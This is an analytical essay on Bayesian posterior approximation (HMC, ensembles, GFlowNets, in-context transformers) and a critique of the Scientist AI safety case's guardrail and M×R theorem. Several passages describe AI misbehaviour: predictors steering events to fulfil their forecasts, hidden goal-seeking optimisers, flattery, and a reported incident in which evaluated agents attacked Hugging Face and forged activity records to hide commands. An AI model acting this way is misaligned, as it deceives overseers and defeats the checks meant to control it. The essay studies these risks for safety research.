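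In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) on a 20-layer image classifier, using 512 specialised chips. Each sample took 70,248 steps, each a pass through all 40,960 training images, and they kept 720 samples from three runs. The computation equalled more than 60 million ordinary passes through the training data. They intended HMC as a reference for judging methods that need less computation, not as a practical method.

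In the table, distance is the total error in the predicted class probabilities, averaged over the test images. The first row shows how much one HMC run differs from the other two. The tested form of variational inference fits a single bell-shaped distribution to the parameters.

| Method | Accuracy | Same top answer as HMC | Distance from HMC | Accuracy on corrupted images | Distance on corrupted images |
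|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 | 70.9% | 0.133 |
| One network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 | 71.0% | 0.334 |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 | 77.0% | 0.220 |
| Variational inference | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.4% | 0.245 |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 | 78.8% | 0.214 |
| Closest variant of SGLD | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 | 76.4% | 0.194 |

The ensemble is about as close to HMC as SGLD is, although researchers often describe ensembles as non-Bayesian. Even the closest method has an average error of about 0.1, while a guardrail that relies on an average may need accuracy to the fourth decimal place.

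The experiment also shows that a method can be well calibrated and still approximate the posterior poorly. A predictor is well calibrated if events happen about as often as its probabilities imply. The ensemble and variational inference gave the best-calibrated predictions, yet variational inference was further from HMC than every other method except a single network.

Calibration tests average over many cases, so they can miss the loss of a rare hypothesis. Suppose the posterior weights are right but a controller drops theory C. The controller then predicts about 3 accidents in 1,000 valve openings, but about 12 happen, and a long enough test would detect the difference. If theory C's weight were one in a million, dropping it would hide about one accident in a million openings, which no realistic calibration test would detect.

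### When the images change

Izmailov and colleagues corrupted the test images in 16 ways, at five levels of intensity. HMC was the most accurate method on clean images but the least accurate on corrupted ones, and at high intensities even a single network was more accurate. Variants of SGLD that came closer to HMC were also less robust to the corruption than plain SGLD.

HMC seems to be close to the exact posterior, and if it is, more computing power wouldn't fix this. The problem is more probably the prior and the class of networks. Changing the prior over parameters had little effect on accuracy on ordinary images, while the architecture mattered much more. This suggests that a designer can't easily adjust such a prior to favour a particular kind of cautious hypothesis.

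In one test, HMC and the ensemble were both worse at recognizing unfamiliar images than a detector built for the purpose. The task was to separate the classifier's usual photographs from pictures of house numbers. Using the classifier's confidence, HMC scored 0.88 and the ensemble 0.85, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The purpose-built detector scored 0.99.

HMC can also miss low-weight hypotheses. Even if all 720 samples were independent, they would have a 5% chance of missing a hypothesis with 0.4% weight. Izmailov and colleagues found no sign that their predictions had failed to converge, but acknowledge that a sampler may never find a region that holds most of the posterior.

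### Ensembles that stop disagreeing

An ensemble signals danger only if its members disagree, and several studies have found less disagreement in ensembles of larger networks. *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) measured the uncertainty that should reflect a lack of knowledge. It should fall steadily as data accumulate and be larger for more complex models. In the methods tested, it did not fall steadily with more data, and it collapsed as the networks grew. A training loss modified to keep ensemble members disagreeing restored the expected pattern without reducing performance. The tests covered only simple fully connected networks, and the paper does not explain the collapse.

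*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) offers a possible explanation for why larger networks in an ensemble disagree less. If each member of an ensemble is itself an average of 100 independent networks, the random differences between members shrink about tenfold. The members can then agree closely even if the 100 networks inside each one disagree strongly. In a test with four data points, members that averaged more networks disagreed less with each other, even far from the data. Wider single networks also disagreed less on handwritten digits, as would be expected if a wide network acts like an average of many smaller ones.

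Collapse also happens at ordinary sizes. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) studied neural networks that process graphs, such as sets of linked documents. The ensemble members learned very similar functions despite their different starting points. Their disagreement was much smaller than the uncertainty each member reported, whereas an earlier study of image regression had found disagreement about five times as large. Such an ensemble smooths out noise, but its members disagree too little to give much warning that a prediction may be wrong.

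### Ensembles of large language models

Training 300 large language models to get 300 hypotheses would be extremely expensive. A more practical ensemble combines models that different companies have already trained, but these models make many of the same mistakes. On one leaderboard dataset in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when their companies and architectures differed.

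*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, compared with typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If n forecasters make errors of similar size with correlation r, their average forecast is about as accurate as that of n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent forecasters. At a correlation of 0.77, three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, and adding more models with the same correlation would not raise this above 1.3.

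These figures concern averages, but a worst-case rule considers every member of an ensemble. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Yet at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. When the vote was wrong, it had usually discarded a correct minority answer that a worst-case rule would have kept.

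But an ensemble can easily include the right answer if weak members count. On questions with four options, at least one of 15 random guessers would pick the right answer 98.7% of the time. A hypothesis is in the plausible set because it has predicted the data well, which a random guesser would not have done. An ensemble of language models has no such requirement unless somebody adds one, and its members have no posterior weights.

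How much models' errors overlap also varies with the task. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) tested five models on 500 calculation problems and found that their patterns of right and wrong answers correlated at only 0.38 to 0.65. It attributes the differences to architecture and training. In fact-checking, *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* found no benefit from changing the model family.

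In that 2026 experiment, a Gemma model and a larger Qwen model made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. The second stage of checking helped most when its errors differed most from those of the first, but choosing a model from another company didn't guarantee that their errors would differ. The experiment compared only six arrangements and two judges.

These studies show that the number of models in an ensemble is a poor measure of how many distinct hypotheses it contains. They all measure mistakes on benchmark questions, so they don't show whether any of the models would predict an unprecedented disaster.

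### Amortised inference

A developer can also train a network to do the inference itself, instead of collecting hypotheses one by one. Most of the computation then happens during training, and each later answer takes a single pass through the network. *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2023) describes a simple version. For each question, the developer draws a hypothesis from the relevant distribution and penalises the network by the squared difference between its output and that hypothesis's answer. The average penalty is lowest when the network outputs the average answer, which is 0.0117 for the valve.

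A generative flow network (GFlowNet) produces individual hypotheses instead of averages. It builds an object in steps, such as a sentence one token at a time, and is trained to produce each finished object with probability proportional to a reward. If the reward is a theory's prior times the probability it gave the data, the network samples from the posterior. For the three theories about the pipe, the rewards are 0.45, 0.045 and 0.005, so a perfectly trained sampler would produce theory C in 1% of its draws. This method avoids computing the sum over all theories, which is the hard part of applying Bayes' rule to a large class of theories.

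*Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (Hu, Jain and colleagues, 2023) applied this to text. Given "The cat was hungry" and "Now the cat is sleepy, not hungry", the sampler generates what happened in between, such as "She ate a mouse". The reward is the probability that a language model assigns to the whole passage. The target is a posterior over explicit explanations, which is closer to what the safety proofs use than a posterior over parameters is. But each explanation covers one passage rather than the world, and the language model supplies both the prior and the likelihood. If that model gives an explanation almost no probability, even a perfect sampler will almost never produce it.

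In their simplest test, a language model had to produce random whole numbers up to 100 with equal probability. Its original distribution had a KL divergence of 3.37 from the target. Reinforcement learning that rewarded every valid number equally left the distribution badly skewed, while GFlowNet training cut the divergence to about 0.0001. The GFlowNet-trained model can't have missed any number, since omitting even one would raise the divergence to about 0.01. However, every number had a target probability of about 1%, so the test didn't include any rare hypotheses.

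Hu and colleagues also report that, with 10 labelled examples, their method was 10.9 percentage points better than ordinary fine-tuning at judging whether a sentence was subjective. On integer arithmetic with 50 demonstrations, it did 63% better than ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. These results show that varied explanations can improve answers, but they don't measure how much of the posterior the sampler covers.

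### Hypotheses that the sampler never finds

A GFlowNet learns only from the objects it encounters in training. *Loss-Guided Auxiliary Agents for Overcoming Mode Collapse in GFlowNets* (2025) illustrates this limitation with a chain of states that has high rewards only at its two ends. At each state, the sampler either stops or moves on. If it initially stops half the time, it reaches the end of a 20-step chain about once in a million attempts, and until it does, it can't learn about the reward there.

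*Mixture of GFlowNets* (2026) warns that the training loss can look converged while the sampler's probabilities are badly wrong for hypotheses it has not discovered. If reaching a hypothesis takes ten choices that the sampler makes with probability 0.1 each, the sampler needs about ten billion attempts to find it. The paper's remedy is to train several samplers that miss different hypotheses, so that a hypothesis is missed only if all of them miss it.

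*Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets* (2026) makes the dependence on coverage precise. It bounds the sum of the KL divergences in both directions between the sampler and its target:

divergence ≤ c × √(2 × coverage ratio × training loss)

The coverage ratio is high if training rarely visits the paths on which the sampler and the target differ. When the loss compares complete paths, c is at most 2. With a loss of one millionth and a coverage ratio of 1, the divergence is at most 0.0028. A theory with a weight of 0.01 would then keep at least half its weight, but a theory with a weight of one millionth could disappear almost completely. With a coverage ratio of a million, the bound rises to 2.8, and either theory could disappear almost completely.

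Amortised inference therefore produces explicit theories, which are the right kind of output, but it does not guarantee that the sampler will find the ones that predict danger. A developer who already suspects a cracked seal can include that explanation in the training data, but cannot do the same for explanations that nobody has thought of.

### Networks that predict as Bayesians in context

A network can also learn to update on evidence in its input without changing its parameters. The developer draws many tasks from a prior, shows the network a few observations from each and trains it to predict the next one. Suppose a developer simulates millions of plants, with the three theories in their prior proportions, and opens the valve in each. Among the plants where the gauge shows zero, 1.17% of openings cause harm. The usual training loss is lowest when the network's probabilities match these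 frequencies, so the best possible network outputs 0.0117 as the probability of harm.

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, state as a theorem that the optimum of training is the mixture prediction, whatever the network's architecture. The posterior is over the tasks that the developer put into the prior and not, as they note, over the network's own parameters. The hypotheses can therefore be explicit theories, and realizability then means that the simulator can produce the true world.

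Agarwal and colleagues tested whether networks reach the optimum on tasks with a known posterior. In one task, a secret rule matches 20 inputs to 20 outputs, one to one. After seeing some of the pairs, the network should give equal probability to every unused output. There are about 2.4 × 10^18 such rules and the training set contained only 100,000, so the network couldn't memorise them all. On new inputs, a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, matched the correct probabilities to within a total error of 0.027. On a second task, tracking a hidden state, the error was 0.018. Simpler networks of similar size had errors orders of magnitude larger.

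These predictions are very good, but an error of 0.027 is larger than theory C's entire weight of 0.01. In the first task, all the rules that fit the data are also equally likely, so none has an unusually low weight.

*Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026) came closer to the case that matters for safety. Half of its rules were arbitrary one-to-one matchings of 16 numbers. The other half were shifts, which add a fixed amount to every number and wrap around at 16. If the first three input-output pairs fit a shift, the shifts have a posterior weight of 0.995. The arbitrary rules that also fit those pairs have a total weight of only about 0.005, and they disagree with the shift about most of the remaining numbers.

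A transformer with 2.8 million parameters learned this task fairly well. When a later pair contradicted the shift, the network's uncertainty jumped in a single step, as an exact posterior's would, so the network could bring back a hypothesis that had almost no weight. This is the best evidence here that a trained network can preserve such hypotheses. But the network revived the hypothesis after the contradicting observation, and in a plant that observation could be the accident.

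The table shows that the same networks failed on other rules. The class-weight error is the average error in the weight that the network implicitly gave to the structured rules. In the tasks with reshuffled labels, each symbol had a different meaning in every sequence.

| Rules that the network had to distinguish | Symbols | Error in uncertainty (bits) | Class-weight error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts and arbitrary rules | Fixed numbers | 0.12 | 0.04 |
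| Shifts and arbitrary rules | Reshuffled labels, with a key | 1.28 | 0.92 |
| Rules that swap pairs, and arbitrary rules | Fixed numbers | 0.011 | 0.004 |
| Rules that swap pairs, and arbitrary rules | Reshuffled labels | 0.009 | 0.003 |
| Rules that multiply and then add, and arbitrary rules | Fixed numbers | 1.11 | 0.87 |

In the failed tasks, the network learned to rule out used outputs but never recognised the structure. It effectively excluded a class of hypotheses that had half of the prior probability and often nearly all of the posterior. Dalal and colleagues could see this because they had the exact answer, which a developer working with real data would not have.

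Changing the inputs can also increase the error. A larger network had an error of 0.008 bits on shifts of ordinary numbers, but 1.42 bits on the reshuffled labels, although the logic of the problem was unchanged.

These failures bear on a claim in Bengio's blog post *AI Scientists*, which proposes one network to generate theories and another to average their answers. Bengio warns that current training methods may lead a network to rely on a single theory, but he also writes that as developers make Bayesian networks larger and train them longer, "we are guaranteed that they will converge" to the optimal answers. That is true if training reaches the optimum. In the experiments, increasing the network from 2.8 million to 316 million parameters barely reduced the error on reshuffled shifts, from 1.28 to 1.17 bits. A ninefold increase in size did not improve results on the rules that multiply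 and add. Dalal and colleagues caution that they didn't try every training method on those rules, so a better method might succeed.

The researchers also tested general-purpose language models on the pair-swapping task. GPT-4o had the smallest class-weight error, at 0.18, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 0.50. The models became more certain as evidence accumulated, but their probabilities were far from the exact posterior. The comparison is rough because the researchers had to estimate those probabilities from partial outputs or 20 samples per question. Newer models may do better.

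### What the output of one network reveals

The in-context results support the idea that a single network can represent a mixture internally, because a network could hardly return the right average in task after task without tracking which hypotheses remained possible. Agarwal and colleagues also found traces of this tracking inside the networks. In one architecture, the internal states formed five clusters, one for each hidden state in the task. But they knew in advance to look for five states, and nobody has a comparable list of a language model's hypotheses about the world.

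The output normally gives only the average. A network that outputs 0.0117 might be combining the three theories about the pipe, or it might represent a single theory under which the risk is 0.0117. The first case calls for an inspection of the seal, but the output is the same in both.

The posterior weights can sometimes be worked out from the averaged prediction. In the shift task, after two pairs that fit a shift, a Bayesian gives the shift's answer a probability of 0.942. The arbitrary rules spread their probability evenly over the 14 unused outputs, so the weight on shifts must be 0.9375. This works because the experimenters know both classes and what each predicts. Even in the pair-swapping task, Dalal and colleagues could extract clean weights for only some questions, because the classes' predictions overlap on the others.

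Asking a language model to explain its reasoning may not help either. When Dalal and colleagues told GPT-4o to reason step by step, it got 9% of the answers right, close to the 6% expected from guessing. The answer to which it directly assigned the highest probability was right 21% of the time, and where the evidence was strong, it gave the right answer a probability of 98.7%. The result comes from one prompt and a small sample, but it suggests that a model's stated reasoning can omit hypotheses that affect its predictions.

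Training several in-context predictors wouldn't recover the separate theories. If all of them reached the optimum, each would output 0.0117, so taking the highest estimate would also give 0.0117. Any disagreement between them would come from training errors rather than from disagreement between plausible theories.

A developer could learn more by asking for the risk of a second opening, supposing that the first had caused harm and left the pipe unchanged. If the first answer came from a single theory with a risk of 0.0117, the second answer would also be 0.0117. With the three theories, the supposed accident shifts most of the weight to theory C, and the answer rises to about 0.70. The method works only if the network is accurate about a situation that is rare in its training data. It also fails when a theory's weight is very low. If theory C's weight were one in a million, the second answer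 would be 0.0139, compared with 0.0136 if the network had dropped theory C completely.

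## 2025–2026: the Scientist AI safety case for a single trained predictor

The worst-case harm bounds need a separate estimate from each plausible theory, which a network that outputs only an average can't provide. The Scientist AI safety case does without those estimates and relies on a single trained predictor. Its central claim is that training is very unlikely to produce a predictor that lets serious harm through.

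### The 2025 proposal

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) proposed an AI system that explains the world instead of pursuing goals in it. The system combines a world model, which generates theories to explain data, with an inference machine, which answers questions. Both represent uncertainty explicitly to avoid overconfident answers. The system could help scientists with research, help developers build more advanced AI safely, and act as a guardrail for AI agents.

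The proposal contains no equations, and its main idea is that understanding is safer than acting. *The Scientist AI*, a later non-technical overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, describes agency as a combination of intelligence, goals and affordances (the actions available to a system). The Scientist AI is supposed to be very intelligent but have few affordances and no goals. The 2025 plan was to keep goals from emerging by making the training objective independent of the system's interactions with the world, or by asking only counterfactual questions.

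Bengio gave a talk called *A Safety Argument for the Scientist AI* at a machine learning conference in December 2025. He and colleagues released the formal version, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, in June 2026 and revised it in July. The paper comes from LawZero, a Montréal nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he summarised the approach as getting safety by building honesty into AI. An honest predictor, in this sense, reports the posterior probability.

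### Observed facts and people's claims

Language models learn from text that people wrote to persuade, entertain or get something done. A model that learns to continue such text may also learn to imitate the writers' goals and repeat their mistakes.

The Scientist AI would learn only from records labelled as factual observations or communication acts. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a program that somebody ran, or a proven statement. Every other record is a communication act, which states who made a claim, where and when. If a website claims that the Earth is flat, for example, the record contains only the true statement that the website made this claim. If the internet filled up with such claims, the predictor would learn more about the people who make them, without having to treat the claims as true.

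In the chemical plant, suppose the pipe holds pressure and there is a 10% chance that its seal has cracked. An inspector writes "seal sound" in the log, as inspectors do for 95% of sound seals and 30% of cracked ones. If the system treats the entry as a claim, Bayes' rule lowers the probability of a crack from 10% to 3.4%, and the probability that opening the valve causes harm is about 5%. If it treats the entry as a fact, it estimates the probability of harm at only 2%.

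The labels have to be right, though, and an agent may be able to forge a record that looks like a measurement. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation. The agents had developed ways to make an activity record show a different command from the one they had run, and about 7% of the agents that investigators examined had tried this on a small scale. A labelling program that accepted such records as facts would give the predictor false evidence about the behaviour the predictor was supposed to check.

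### The explanation generator

Few records outside science and mathematics are direct observations, so the predictor needs another way to learn what is true. A second network, the Explainer, proposes statements that might account for a record. If the record is a claim, one of these statements must be that the claim is true. For a log entry claiming that a seal is sound, the Explainer must propose "the seal is sound" and might add "the inspector was in a hurry". The predictor gives each statement a probability, and training adjusts these probabilities according to how well the statements explain the records.

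After training, the Explainer can also propose several sets of statements. The predictor estimates how likely they are to be true, and the system averages the resulting predictions. With exact probabilities, the choice of statements wouldn't matter, since averaging over whether any statement is true gives the same answer. With an approximate predictor, the calculation may leave out the danger if the Explainer proposes no statement about the seal. Amortised inference has the same problem with undiscovered hypotheses.

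A deeper problem is that the predictor may not interpret a factual statement as intended. It might take "the seal is sound" to mean "an inspector would say that the seal is sound", which is nearly equivalent wherever inspectors are reliable. Bengio and colleagues expect the predictor to adopt the literal meaning, because one fact about the world can explain many people's claims, measurements and disagreements at once. They present this as an assumption that developers should test, for instance by checking whether answers stay consistent across paraphrases and translations and differ properly between facts and claims.

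### The posterior as the only minimum

In the 2026 paper, a hypothesis is a causal model, meaning a program that specifies how each variable in the world depends on others. The prior favours shorter programs. The prior and a fixed training dataset together determine the posterior. The predictor takes a statement and a context and returns a probability.

Bengio and colleagues require a training loss that is zero when every answer matches the posterior and positive otherwise. No dishonest solution can then reach zero loss, but an optimiser may still fail to find the posterior. On reshuffled labels, for example, the transformers that Dalal and colleagues trained stayed far from the optimum.

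The paper's accuracy result has the same gap. It concerns confident mistakes, such as an answer below 0.05 when the posterior probability is above 0.10. Any such answer is off by more than 0.05, so if errors that large become vanishingly rare among the questions users ask, confident mistakes do too. The proof is correct, but it assumes the difficult part, that training converges to the posterior on those questions. The result also allows errors on rare questions, which an agent could search for.

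### No reward for changing the world

A predictor might lower its loss by making its forecasts come true. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.5, so the best possible forecast has an expected log loss of 0.69. If announcing a forecast of 0.9 raises the event's actual probability to 0.9, the expected loss falls to 0.33. Training that scores forecasts after people have acted on them would therefore favour predictors that make the world more predictable.

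Bengio and colleagues ban any training signal based on the consequences of deploying the predictor's answers. The ban covers the loss, the rule for updating parameters and the choice of which saved version of the network to use. Developers may record what happened after deployment and include it in a larger dataset for a later training run, but only as ordinary evidence.

The predictor may still forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. It treats an answer as an intervention, meaning something an outside party sets, and estimates what would happen if the system announced a given probability. Separate code, called the scaffold, then looks for an answer that remains correct after people hear it. For example, a price forecast should match the price after the market reacts to the forecast. If several answers meet this condition, the scaffold chooses between them by a rule that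 people can inspect, such as picking the one with the lowest risk of harm.

The paper also states the ban mathematically, as a condition called consequence invariance. Training meets this condition if it treats a predictor the same way after swapping possible futures that are equally likely under the prior, with the past unchanged. Such swaps don't affect the exact posterior, because they change neither the prior nor the data.

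In one of the paper's examples, a number moves up or down by one at each step. If the announced forecast of a rise is between 1/4 and 3/4, the probability of a rise equals that forecast. Every forecast in that range is correct, so a predictor could steer the number by choosing which one to announce. To reach +5 from anywhere, it would have to favour a rise at both +3 and −3. But a predictor that is unaffected by swapping up and down must favour a fall at −3 if it favours a rise at +3, so it can't steer towards +5 from both positions. It could still steer towards zero, because swapping up and down leaves zero unchanged.

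It is much less clear which future would be the mirror image of an explosion. Bengio and colleagues say that the protection depends on how many suitable symmetries exist, which they do not analyse. The formal condition also applies to the training process rather than to the finished predictor, which may be asymmetric because of its random starting point. They concede that outsiders would find the condition hard to verify, and they leave its exact relationship to the simpler ban for later work.

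The ban could also be hard to keep in practice. If a company trains ten predictors and keeps the one that customers like best, it has selected a predictor by its consequences, even if each training run followed the rules.

### The guardrail

The guardrail compares the probability of harm if the system releases an answer with the probability if it withholds the answer. Developers first specify the harmful event, which they can do in ordinary language. The guardrail then calculates

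rise = log-odds of harm if released − log-odds of harm if withheld

where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), and a negative rise counts as zero. If the rise reaches a set limit, the system gives no answer.

Suppose the answer would lead an operator to open the valve. The predictor estimates the risk at 1.17% with the valve open and 0.1% with it shut, a rise of about 2.5 in log-odds. With a limit of 1 on the rise, the guardrail withholds the answer, although 1.17% is well below the plant's 5% limit. But if pressure is already building up, an answer that raises the risk from 4% to 10% passes, because the rise is only 0.98. The rule limits the relative increase in risk, so it is more permissive when the situation is already dangerous. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, and say that cases where withholding is risky need a separate analysis.

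Small rises can also add up. If each of 1,000 answers raises the log-odds of harm by 0.01 and the effects accumulate, the odds grow about 22,000-fold, which would turn a risk of one in a million into about 2%. The paper therefore sets a second limit, on the total rise in log-odds over the deployment. A predictor counts as dangerous if the system exceeds this limit even with its guardrail running.

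### What the new argument gives up

"Dangerous" has a special meaning here because the exact posterior, not the true world, determines the total rise. The table compares this approach with the earlier bound that used the plausible set.

| | Harm bound of 2024–2025 | Safety case of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate that the guardrail uses | The highest in the plausible set | The trained predictor's own |
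| Standard for judging safety | The true theory | The exact posterior |
| Source of the randomness | The data | The training run |
| Quantity the designer has to bound | The weight of the true theory | The share of dangerous predictors, and how much training increases it |

Even if theory C, the cracked seal, is true, the exact posterior risk of opening the valve is still 0.0117. If the total limit is 3, a predictor that approves this one opening doesn't count as dangerous, because the rise under the posterior is only 2.5. The plausible-set guardrail would have blocked the opening if its cut-off were low enough.

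In return, the system needs no list of theories and no lower bound on the weight of the true one. The accuracy argument still assumes that the class contains a correct causal model, but the main safety theorem does not. The network only has to output a probability, as networks already do.

### The main theorem

Imagine training the same network design many times from different random starting points. Sort all the resulting predictors into narrow bands according to their loss, and do the same for the untrained networks. The theorem uses two numbers:

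- R is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any loss band before training.
- M is a multiplier that limits enrichment. At every step of training and in every band, the dangerous fraction is at most M times what it was in that band before training.

The theorem states that the probability of having a dangerous predictor at any given step is at most M × R. The proof adds up the bands:

P(dangerous after t steps)

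= Σ P(band after t steps) × P(dangerous after t steps, given the band)

≤ Σ P(band after t steps) × M × (dangerous fraction in the band before training)

≤ M × R × Σ P(band after t steps) = M × R

The last sum is 1 because every predictor is in exactly one band. The proof also assumes that training can't produce kinds of predictor that had no chance of appearing at the start.

| Loss | Share of networks before training | Share after training | Dangerous fraction before training |
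|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.989 | 0 | 1 in 10 million |
| Medium | 0.010 | 0.1 | 1 in 1 million |
| Low | 0.001 | 0.9 | 5 in 1 million |

In this invented example, R is 5 in 1 million. If M is 100, the probability of a dangerous predictor is at most 0.0005. Training moved nearly all the networks into the band with the highest dangerous fraction, but the theorem allows for that by using that band.

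Bengio and colleagues describe the theorem as algebraic once the limit on enrichment is granted. Some multiplier M almost always exists, but it may be too large for the bound to be useful. If R were 10^−20,000 and M were 10^20,000, the bound would be 1. Any safety the theorem offers depends on the arguments that R is tiny and that M is not enormous.

### How rare are dangerous predictors?

The argument for a tiny R is that serious harm usually requires many mistakes in particular places. A predictor with a given loss can be wrong in many ways, and few of them would repeatedly let the same harmful plan through.

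An appendix makes this precise for an idealised case in which the predictors in a band are points on a sphere around the exact posterior, with one dimension per question, and every point is equally likely. With a million questions, 10,000 of them critical for safety, a typical predictor has 1% of its squared error on the critical questions. If a predictor is dangerous only when that share is at least 2%, the appendix's formula gives a dangerous fraction below 10^−849.

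The main text gives the example of a mental health chatbot that gradually harms 100 users, with 100 conversational turns per user at which the guardrail should have stepped in. If 1% of the predictors in a band make each of these 10,000 errors, and the errors are independent, the fraction that make all of them is 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

The result of this calculation depends on the errors being independent. A network answers every question with the same parameters, so one flaw can cause many errors. Suppose 1 in 1,000 predictors in the band has learned to treat growing emotional dependence on a chatbot as harmless, and that this flaw causes all 10,000 errors. The dangerous fraction is then at least 0.001, whatever the other predictors do. If R were exactly 0.001, the theorem would guarantee a risk of at most 1% with M = 10, but it would guarantee nothing with M = 1,000.

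Bengio and colleagues state that the 1% figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. They also warn that their geometric argument can fail if harmful errors lie in directions that many low-loss predictors share. These caveats are correct, but they remove the reason to think R is anywhere near 10^−20,000. Nobody has measured how common shared flaws are, so 1 in 1,000 is no better supported. It does illustrate why the number of independent causes matters, rather than the number of errors.

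A shared flaw would also be hard to detect from the loss. Suppose the posterior gives a 20% chance of harm on the questions about emotional dependence, and the flawed predictor answers 1%. The Kullback–Leibler divergence for each such answer is about 0.43 nats. The paper requires training to include a minimum share of safety questions. If that share is 10%, and 1 in 1,000 safety questions concerns emotional dependence, the flaw adds only about 0.00004 nats to the average loss. A predictor with the flaw could easily be in the same band as one without it.

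The counting argument is also weaker when a single mistake is enough to cause harm. If one wrong approval opens the valve on a cracked seal, and 1% of predictors make that mistake, the dangerous fraction is about 0.01. The paper restricts its argument to harms that need many errors or very large ones. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) lists one-off honest mistakes among the things the case doesn't cover.

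### Does training make them more common?

The ban on consequences matters most for M. If nothing in training rewards harm, dangerous predictors can become more common within a band only if they share some other property that the optimiser favours. The paper measures this effect through the features that training can respond to, such as the gradients and curvature of the loss. Suppose 1 in a million predictors in a band is dangerous overall, but 1 in 1,000 among those with especially flat loss surfaces. Training that favours flat surfaces could then raise the dangerous fraction by a factor of up to 1,000.

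Bengio and colleagues expect such accidental clues to be weak compared with the rarity of dangerous predictors. This is plausible for an elaborate hidden plan, which nothing in particular about training favours, but much less convincing for a simple blind spot. Optimisers tend to find some solutions far more often than others, so if the blind spot makes the rest of the task easier to learn, most training runs may end up with it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that models share wrong answers, which is a reason to doubt that trained networks make errors at random. However, those models had a different training objective, and their shared data may explain much of the overlap.

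The ban does remove one important cause of enrichment. Reinforcement learning that rewards a predictor for getting plans approved would directly encourage it to underestimate harm, and M could then be enormous. Training an ordinary language model to please its users creates a milder version of this incentive. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* blames that milder version for flattery and unintended goals.

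### The fallback in the limit of compute

An appendix gives a simpler result for readers who don't accept the limit on enrichment. As computing power grows without bound, the trained predictor approaches the exact posterior, so the guarded system approaches an ideal one that uses the posterior itself. If the ideal system is safe, the real one approaches safety too.

This argument assumes that the predictor converges to the posterior on the relevant questions and that the ideal guardrail keeps the total rise in log-odds within its limit over the whole deployment. The guardrail's check on each answer doesn't establish the second assumption, because many small rises can accumulate. Bengio and colleagues say developers would have to check or assume it for each harm and each kind of deployment, for example by giving the system a fixed risk budget across all its answers.

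A trained guardrail may also differ from the ideal one when the posterior puts the rise from an answer exactly at the limit. The ideal guardrail withholds the answer, but the trained predictor may always estimate the rise very slightly too low, so the trained guardrail releases it. A slightly stricter limit for the trained guardrail would fix this.

The limit result doesn't establish how much compute is enough, and measuring error in log-odds makes the accuracy requirement strict. If the true posterior risk is 0.001 and the network outputs 0.0001, the error in probability is only 0.0009, but the error in log-odds is 2.3. The paper prevents infinite values by raising probabilities below a small floor to that floor. The network's errors then have to be small compared with the floor, whereas the best transformers that Agarwal and colleagues tested had total errors of about 0.02.

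### Hidden optimisers and unspoken knowledge

Training might produce a network that contains its own goal-seeking process, the neural counterpart of a deceptive hypothesis. Bengio and colleagues reply that errors are dangerous only if they lower many harm estimates in a coordinated way, whether they come from such a process, ordinary approximation or an exaggerated belief in some malicious actor. R and M already count every predictor whose errors do this.

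That is true of the theorem, but it leaves the question open. A hidden optimiser is a single mechanism that could coordinate thousands of errors, so a calculation that assumes independent errors is especially unsuitable for it. The better argument is that the training signal never favours such a mechanism for its effects on the world. Training could still favour it for another reason, for example because planning helps with prediction.

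The exact posterior might also give some weight to a hypothesis in which a malicious agent produced the data. According to the paper, this would make the guardrail more cautious, since such a hypothesis predicts harm, and people could discover the hypothesis by examining the explanations. But the guardrail averages risk across hypotheses, so one with a weight of one in a million can add at most one in a million to the estimated risk.

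A related problem is eliciting latent knowledge, or getting a model to report what it internally represents and not just what sounds acceptable. The Scientist AI must state its explanations in ordinary language, and the predictor checks each statement. The training loss would penalise a misleading explanation unless its probabilities were consistent with one another. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this solves only part of the problem, because a network may represent things it can't put into words. They argue that the theorem doesn't need a full solution, since hidden knowledge is dangerous only if it leads to coordinated errors.

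One objection to Scientist AI is that nobody can compute the exact posterior. Its proponents reply that approximation errors call for wider safety margins and more withheld answers, but don't give the predictor a reason to steer the world. This reply addresses the predictor's motives but not how wide the margins should be, which depends on an error that developers can't measure without the exact posterior.

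### Trying to prove the case wrong

The paper proposes a test of the claim that dangerous predictors are rare. Developers would train many predictors from independent starting points, sort them by loss and attack the ones in the bands where training ends up. Finding many dangerous predictors in a narrow band would refute the claim. A second test would check whether developers can use gradients, curvature or the optimiser's state to predict which ones in a band are dangerous. If they can, M may be large.

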